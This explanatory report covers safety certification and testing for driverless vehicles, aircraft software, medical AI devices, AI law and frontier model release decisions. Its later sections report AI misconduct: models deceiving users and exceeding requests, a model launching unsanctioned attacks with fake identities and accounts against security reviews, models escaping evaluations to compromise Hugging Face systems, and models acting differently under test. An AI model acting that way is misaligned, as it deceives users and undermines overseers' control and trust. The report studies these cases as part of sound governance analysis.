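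The Alliance also complains that the rules don't specify how many scenarios are "sufficient", which leaves manufacturers with an "infinite test space". Manufacturers do need to know when they can stop testing. An authority could require a stopping rule without setting the same number for everyone, by asking each manufacturer to state in advance the failure rate it intends to rule out and the confidence it needs. This would not settle whether the scenarios were the right ones.

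The text of Regulation 185 also has gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom told the UN group in September 2026 that some requirements had no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions had no corresponding requirement. If there is no defined way to assess a requirement, the only evidence of compliance may be the manufacturer's word. Countries have since set up workshops to discuss how to apply the rules, and a second phase of drafting runs to at least 2028. One topic is remote support, including what a vehicle should do when expected help doesn't arrive. The Austin school bus case suggests that the group should also consider what happens when the help is wrong.

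### When the rules take effect

The vote on 24 June established GTR 26, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating a global technical regulation into its own rules. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing.

Regulation 185 has not yet entered into force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties to the agreement (at least 13) object. That is unlikely because the parties that took part in the June vote were unanimous. This timetable contradicts a June report by UN News that the rules would take effect in roughly a month.

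The guidance on interpreting the regulation will probably come later than the regulation itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so authorities may receive their first applications while the guidance is still a draft.

### European, Chinese and American rules for driverless vehicles

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 combines performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the documents are necessary because automated driving systems are complex, and they must address safety over the system's whole lifetime. The EU rules already contained the main elements of Regulation 185, including a safety management system, but gave prescribed tests a larger role.

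The EU regulation also suggests an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market, which is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure bound, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to support that figure at 95% confidence. No manufacturer could do this before release, so the figure is more useful as a target from which engineers can derive requirements for parts of the system, as Pai did for the airport sign detector.

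China has gone further toward fixed tests. It told the UN group that its national regulation builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Its mandatory 2026 standard includes set test scenarios. If every vehicle has to handle the same cut-in by another car, an authority can compare results and manufacturers know what is required. But manufacturers can tune their software to known scenarios, as developers of driving planners have done with benchmarks. An authority can limit this by publishing the types of scenario but varying the speeds, positions and weather without notice.

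*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) compares when regulators get most of their evidence under type approval and American self-certification. Type approval depends on tests and documents from before the sale, while self-certification depends more on reports that arrive afterwards. US federal standards govern equipment such as brakes, and none of them requires an automated driving system to pass a driving test. As of July 2026, NHTSA had proposed but not finalized updates to two of these standards for automated vehicles.

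American law makes it hard to copy Regulation 185. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, whereas a safety case is a document whose quality is a matter of judgement. The Alliance argues that reviewing safety cases before deployment would amount to type approval, which NHTSA lacks the legal authority and technical staff to carry out. It suggests that NHTSA instead require documents through a different kind of regulation and audit them.

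Consumer Reports fears that safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless NHTSA or an independent expert evaluates them. Both positions allow somebody outside the company to read the safety case, but they disagree mainly about whether that person can delay a launch. Consumer Reports has the better argument for a company's first driverless vehicles, because a fault found after launch may already have injured someone. Its argument is weaker when a company makes a small change to a fleet with a long record.

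NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for manufacturers. In July 2026 it asked for comments, due by July 2027, on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and other topics.

### The dispute over Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, needs a driver to watch the road, so Regulation 185 does not cover it. However, its application for approval shows how the European process works when countries disagree.

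EU law allows one country to approve new technology provisionally on its own territory. Other countries may accept that approval, and a vote of member states can extend it to the whole EU. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system in April 2026. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) counts Italy as the twelfth of 27 member states to support it. Tesla needs 15, together representing 65% of the EU's population. The population rule gives extra weight to Germany, whose transport minister backed fast approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

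Speed is one point of contention. RDW's original approval let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. On 3 November, RDW approved changes requested by Tesla that reduce this margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h, which cuts the energy of a collision at top speed by almost half. This is a large change seven months after the first approval, and any country that had accepted that approval without examining the speed margin had good reason to review its decision.

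Tesla also pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails obtained by Reuters and described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Companies often argue with regulators about cost, and the pressure does not prove that RDW lowered its standards. But other countries are relying on this review, so they have a reasonable claim to see what RDW tested and what it left out.

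The decision is still open. Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026) reported that the committee of member states had discussed the application at two meetings without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported on 25 November that the next meeting would be on 15 December, and the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval.

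### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

An aircraft manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues after finding that the design meets its airworthiness rules. Software doesn't receive a separate type certificate, so the manufacturer has to show that it is acceptable as part of the aircraft, usually by following DO-178C, the guidance document that calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of the most critical code.

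Engineers begin by asking what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the worst outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet:

| Worst outcome | Permitted rate of the outcome, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every statement and decision, with MC/DC |
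| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | May be more frequent | D | 26 | No requirement |

Level A has 71 objectives, one of which is that tests cover the software's requirements. For 30 of the objectives, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it.

The rates in the second column apply to the outcome, not to the software. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail through wear by testing many of them. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the beginning, and it fails when an input exposes one. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often such inputs occur, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test long enough to measure a rate of one in a billion hours. DO-178C accordingly says that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate,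 so engineers can't treat "level A" as one failure in a billion hours in their safety calculations.

This approach is more honest than inventing a number, but nobody has measured how much safer software becomes when developers meet 71 objectives instead of 62. Littlewood and Strigini's argument means that the decision to accept level A as good enough for a catastrophic function is a judgement about acceptable risk, informed by a long history of flying.

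The method also depends on engineers rating severity correctly. MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically, activated wrongly in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In a 2019 report on Boeing's safety assumptions, the NTSB found that the company had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Its simulator tests activated MCAS but did not reproduce the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Those alarms made the real emergencies much harder to understand. MCAS did what its requirements specified, so more thorough coverage of its code would not have revealed the danger.

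### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they cannot trace the value of a particular neural network weight, such as 0.31, to any requirement.

EASA's "learning assurance" adds objectives for data and training to the usual ones for software. Much of it resembles AMLAS, including the requirements for representative data and separate test sets. Developers also have to verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because conversion often rounds the weights, which can change some of the model's outputs.

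SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, are developing an industry standard for the same purpose, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Like EASA's guidance, it sets out a development process for machine-learning components that fits into the existing aircraft certification process.

Neither EASA's guidance on machine learning nor ARP6983 yet has the standing of DO-178C. ARP6983 was still a draft in late 2025. EASA published its first guidance in 2021 and extended it in 2024 from systems that assist people to systems that work with them as a team. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications and invited comments into February 2026. EASA's guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, so an aircraft could not keep adjusting its model in flight.

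Learning assurance raises the same question as DO-178C and has a shorter track record. Following the process gives reason to expect a better model, but it doesn't show that the model fails less than once in a billion hours. For functions whose failure would be most dangerous, manufacturers will probably still need a conventional system that can take over or limit what the model does.

### FDA clearance of medical devices

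Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on sale. This means that the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which doesn't require a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

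Relying on predicates saves manufacturers from proving the same thing again, but small differences can add up. Suppose a device finds 95% of tumours, and the FDA accepts as equivalent a successor that finds 93%. If each later device uses the previous one as its predicate and loses another two percentage points, the fifth successor will find 85%. A reviewer can prevent this by also comparing each new device with current medical practice.

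Some software is used without going through this process. For example, hospitals adopted Epic's original sepsis model without FDA clearance, so no regulator had checked whether its accuracy would hold at those hospitals.

### How thoroughly manufacturers test cleared devices

In a retrospective study of a medical device, testers run the device on records or images that hospitals already have. In a prospective study, they enrol patients and then follow what happens. Prospective studies cost more, but they can reveal whether staff take poor images or ignore the device's warnings.

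*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, and none of the 54 devices that the researchers considered high-risk had a prospective one. The summaries for 93 devices didn't report evaluation at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have done better studies that the summaries left out, but hospitals without access to those studies can't use them to decide whether to buy a device.

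Wu and colleagues also showed why the number of test sites matters. They trained models to recognise a collapsed lung using X-rays from one hospital system, and the models performed worse on X-rays from other systems, a drop that a single-site study would have missed.

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024) looked at 521 authorised devices. It found prospective validation for 148, including 22 tested in randomised trials, and no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). The two studies covered different sets of devices and used different definitions, so comparing them doesn't show how much practice improved. Both found that most devices lacked public evidence from a prospective study.

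Better studies are feasible. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They set minimums in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and measured 87% and 91%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the minimum. Even so, the trial tested the device in the kind of clinic that would use it, with ordinary staff taking the photographs.

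Not every device needs such a trial. Software that measures the volume of an organ on a scan may only need to be tested on a varied set of scans with reliable measurements. The case for prospective testing is much stronger when a device's output determines who sees a doctor, because its effect depends on what patients and staff do next.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer that improves a cleared device normally has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and get a new clearance if it could. If developers retrain an AI model several times a year, the manufacturer might have to apply almost continuously or leave patients using an outdated version.

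In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer doesn't need another application to release an update that follows the plan. For example, a company might want its eye-screening device to work with a second camera. Its plan might require new photographs from five clinics and a sensitivity of at least 85% with each camera. If the updated model reaches only 83% with the new camera, the company can't release it under the plan.

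The law also limits the gradual decline described above. A manufacturer that uses such a device as a predicate must compare its new product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one modified under the plan.

These plans seem a good compromise, because the FDA can examine the tests before anyone knows the results. They work less well if a company tries many updates on the same test data, since an inadequate update may eventually pass by chance. The company should therefore add fresh test data and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

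Vehicle regulators are also looking for a way to allow updates without re-approving each one. UN Regulation 156, an earlier rule on software updates, requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved and, if it does, to seek an extension of the approval. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed certifying how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, testing and changes, so that authorities would not have to re-approve updated models. The FDA's plans are stricter because they specify the changes and tests for a particular product. The Dutch proposal would be easier to apply to software that changes often, but authorities would have to trust the company's process to handle unforeseen updates.

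Both methods can miss side effects such as the one that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. If only updates expected to affect safety need approval, the manufacturer has to foresee the effect. That is especially hard with an end-to-end driving system, in which a single model does everything from interpreting images to choosing the path. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need separate requirements, partly because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. As with AI agents, rerunning a varied sample of old tests after every update would help catch side effects.

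### Whether approval extends the experiment onto public roads

Eriksson (2026) argues that approval now extends the experiment onto public roads. The argument is persuasive for Regulation 185, which makes reporting after release part of the evidence about safety. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, says the rules should not count as "definitive validation" of the technology. If authorities approve a vehicle before they know how often it kills people, and find out by counting deaths after release, then other road users are taking part in something much like an experiment, and unlike patients in a medical trial, they can't refuse.

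The usual reply is that monitoring after release is unavoidable, because no test programme can cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles beforehand. The same limit applies in medicine, where a trial of 900 people is unlikely to reveal a harm that affects one in 10,000. Kalra and Groves's argument about the harm caused by waiting also supports it.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the ethical part of Eriksson's argument. The fact that some uncertainty has to remain at launch doesn't justify uncertainty that a few months of track tests could have removed. It also doesn't determine how many vehicles a company should release at first, or what results should make the company stop. People who run medical trials often decide such things in advance, and an independent committee can halt the trial if patients come to harm.

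Authorities could ask the same of driverless fleets. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A regulator might let a new operator drive a million miles with a small fleet, and pause the service if it had eight or more such crashes. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 4% chance of triggering the pause. A fleet with twice the crash rate would trigger it only about half the time, so the regulator would need to check again at two and five million miles. It would also need separate rules for serious violations such as passing a school bus.

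Such a rule works only if the authority learns about the crashes, and Cruise's incomplete reports show that it can't assume it will. Authorities therefore need access to recorded data and a way for police, schools and the public to report incidents directly.

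## Testing duties in AI law and developers' release decisions

Most AI software, from tools that rank job applicants to general-purpose chatbots, goes on sale without the kind of approval that aircraft and medical devices need. The European Union's AI Act requires testing of systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Developers of general-purpose models still largely decide for themselves when a model is fit for release.

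### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 9(8) requires testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

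The Act doesn't define "probabilistic", which could refer to a limit on an error rate or to a required level of confidence that the true rate is within that limit.

Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The technical documentation must explain why the chosen metrics suit the system and include signed and dated test reports. Providers therefore have to make and defend all four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe, without a numerical target from the Act.

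Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act into specific checks. Some are tests, which measure what a system does, and others are controls, which examine procedures and safeguards. For robustness and accuracy, they list five tests and two controls. The tests include injecting faults and attacking the system to find weaknesses.

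The only test they list under accuracy is whether the model is calibrated, which is not enough for a hiring tool. If 10% of applicants are suitable, a tool that gives every applicant a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an employer choose between them.

All seven of Buscemi and colleagues' checks on human oversight are controls. An assessor confirms, for example, that a person can override the system, but no check measures how often people notice its mistakes. A provider could measure this by inserting wrong recommendations into a sample of cases and counting how many the reviewers correct. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive, so an assessor could add such a test.

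### Who assesses conformity, and from when

For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do assessments. AI in a medical device or other regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which may also involve a notified body.

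Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to one, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft standard for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, could settle how providers choose, measure and report metrics, which would make results easier to compare. But it has to cover uses as different as hiring, exam marking and border checks, so it is unlikely to set a minimum score for any of them.

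Late standards are one reason the duties don't apply yet. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also cites member states' delays in setting up the bodies and procedures for conformity assessment. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without doing the tests in Article 9, although laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

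### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. It starts by listing the risks. The tool might overlook suitable applicants, overlook women more often than men, or change its recommendation when someone saves the same CV in a different format. Recruiters might also reject, without looking further, everyone the tool doesn't recommend. That misuse is foreseeable even if the manual forbids it. If employers use the tool to choose apprentices, the company must also consider its effects on applicants under 18.

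To measure any of this, the company needs to know which applicants were suitable, and the Act lets it choose how to determine that. It has many past recruiter decisions, but these may contain the bias it is trying to detect. Records of job performance exist only for people whom employers hired. A panel of experienced recruiters could judge a sample of applications with the names removed, but this costs more and still relies on opinion.

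Suppose it uses a panel and sets two thresholds. The tool must recommend at least 80% of suitable applicants, and the rates for men and women must differ by less than 5 percentage points. In the test, it recommends 246 of 300 suitable men (82%) and 79 of 100 suitable women (79%). The overall rate is 81% and the gap is 3 points, so the tool passes.

A rival company with identical results would fail its own test if its second threshold required 95% confidence that women were less than 5 points behind men. With only 100 women, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 6 points in women's favour to 12 points in men's. If the gap stayed at 3 points, the rival would need about 2,100 suitable applicants of each sex to pass.

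The rival's threshold is better because a company that looks only at the measured gap has no reason to test more people. Either company could still argue that its own threshold was appropriate.

The first company then completes its documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to examine the test before the tool goes on sale. Authorities can demand the documents later, but they may have no reason to until rejected applicants complain, and few applicants will know that the tool overlooked them.

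### Testing rules in the United States

In the United States, the main federal testing rules for AI cover the government's own use. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs is high-impact.

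It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including an impact assessment, human oversight and testing that reflects the results they expect in real use. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model can test it by sending queries and studying the answers. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a written waiver. As in Europe, the agency has to decide what result is good enough.

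California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make bias testing, or its absence, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, but don't require employers to test. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, though it doesn't require an outside audit.

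Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor within the year before using an automated hiring tool, and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor must divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool recommends 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

The city therefore prescribes the metric and requires an independent auditor, but it sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks suitable people. Under the EU's rules, the company must meet a threshold, but it chooses both the metric and the threshold and checks its own work. A law that required both an independent auditor and compliance with a threshold would be stronger than either set of rules.

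The city's law also leaves employers to judge whether it covers their tool. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. Some of the other employers probably had no tool that the law covers, but an outsider can't tell which.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed outside testing for the most advanced models. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included independent audits and uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

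By 4 December there were three main proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and what a model must achieve:

| Bill | Who tests | What a developer needs before release |
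|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |

The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company's own staff use a model. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers may have replaced today's models several times.

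The White House may act sooner. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has told developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The value of those audits will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

For now, a developer's own framework serves much of the purpose of a certificate. Twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria and note that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable. Such laws give legal weight to thresholds that the companies wrote themselves.

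OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California law and a public summary of its commitments under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It addresses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

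For most of these categories, OpenAI defines tiers of capability. In the middle tier for loss of control, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Before release, OpenAI runs tests on which certain scores, fixed in advance, suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. It then considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because it couldn't rule this out. If it accepts the remaining risk, it records why, and what might make that reasoning fail.

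The process is much like Article 9, including the freedom to decide what is acceptable. However, the tiers mostly describe what a model can do. They set no limit on how often a model may deceive its users and still go on sale, which was the issue with GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had planned to release that model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

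OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the preceding model, covers several kinds of behaviour, with separate sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users, misbehaviour in realistic work environments and unintended communication between agents. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, also tested that model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

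Shelving the new model the day before its developer conference was commercially costly for OpenAI, and Jackson mentions users who promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to shelve it anyway is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, as the White House's Blueprint recommended.

It is weaker evidence that the right models are released. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK institute reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real.

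One Astra model therefore met OpenAI's standard and the next did not, but the explanation Jackson relays includes no score or limit to show what that standard was. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). To show that the model had improved and the standard had not changed, OpenAI would need to publish results from the same tests for all three models and the thresholds it had set beforehand.

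Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the decision was also internal. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders made recommendations, senior management accepted or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the result. The newer governance framework says that OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside evaluators, so this step is optional.

### Reviews before release and safety cases

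A review at launch can come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models escaped from internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

OpenAI now divides its precautions into three stages, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Researchers first contain a new model in a sandbox, then test its alignment and monitor it closely while staff use it, and finally protect against misuse and misalignment when the public uses it. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

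OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

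SMIRK's safety case had gaps even though it covered only a single pedestrian detector. A safety case for a general-purpose model would need a much narrower top claim than "the model is safe". A team might be able to support a claim such as "Staff can use this model for coding, inside this sandbox, for the next month".

### What existing certificates cover

AI companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has a working management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, monitoring and a way to correct problems. Buscemi and colleagues describe the standard as process-oriented. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models for deception without checking how often any of them deceives. Under this kind of certification, GPT-6.1 Astra could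 count as a success because the procedure caught the fault.

A few schemes do test behaviour. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades language models on their answers to about 12,000 hidden prompts that invite harmful responses. For the top grade, fewer than 0.1% of the answers (about 12) can be unsafe. The threshold is clear and the test is defined, but the test covers only conversation, so a model could earn the top grade and still lie about code it had written.

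AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025 by a company that insures AI agents, comes closer to certification. It combines an audit of a company's safeguards with repeated adversarial tests of its agent. It applies to a particular product, such as a customer service agent, so the range of uses is manageable. No established scheme appears to certify that a general-purpose model behaves safely across all its uses.

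### The dispute over independent certification

Advocates of independent certification argue that a developer that delays a release can lose customers to a less scrupulous competitor. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions. ARI (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits against government standards. They point to companies that had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. OpenAI itself asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release.

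Sceptics reply that nobody can yet measure the property being certified. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each falls short. A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A fixed pass mark would also encourage developers to train models for the certifier's questions, and a hospital or bank might drop its own checks because a model is certified. These are good reasons not to certify a general-purpose model as safe.

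They are much weaker reasons not to have an independent examiner. An auditor doesn't need to settle how to measure alignment to check that a developer set its thresholds before testing, ran every test it reported, disclosed the failures and applied the same standard to each model. The auditor can also repeat a sample of the tests with new questions. Aviation authorities do something similar when they approve software without claiming to know its failure rate. Such an audit would have made OpenAI's decisions about the three Astra models much easier to judge.

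The verifier's independence then matters more than the precision of the metrics. If developers can choose and pay their own verifiers, a verifier that blocks a release may lose its next contract, and lenient verifiers will attract business. Government evaluators avoid that conflict but need staff who understand systems that the companies struggle to measure. A regulator could instead assign private verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from an industry levy, so that none depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing.
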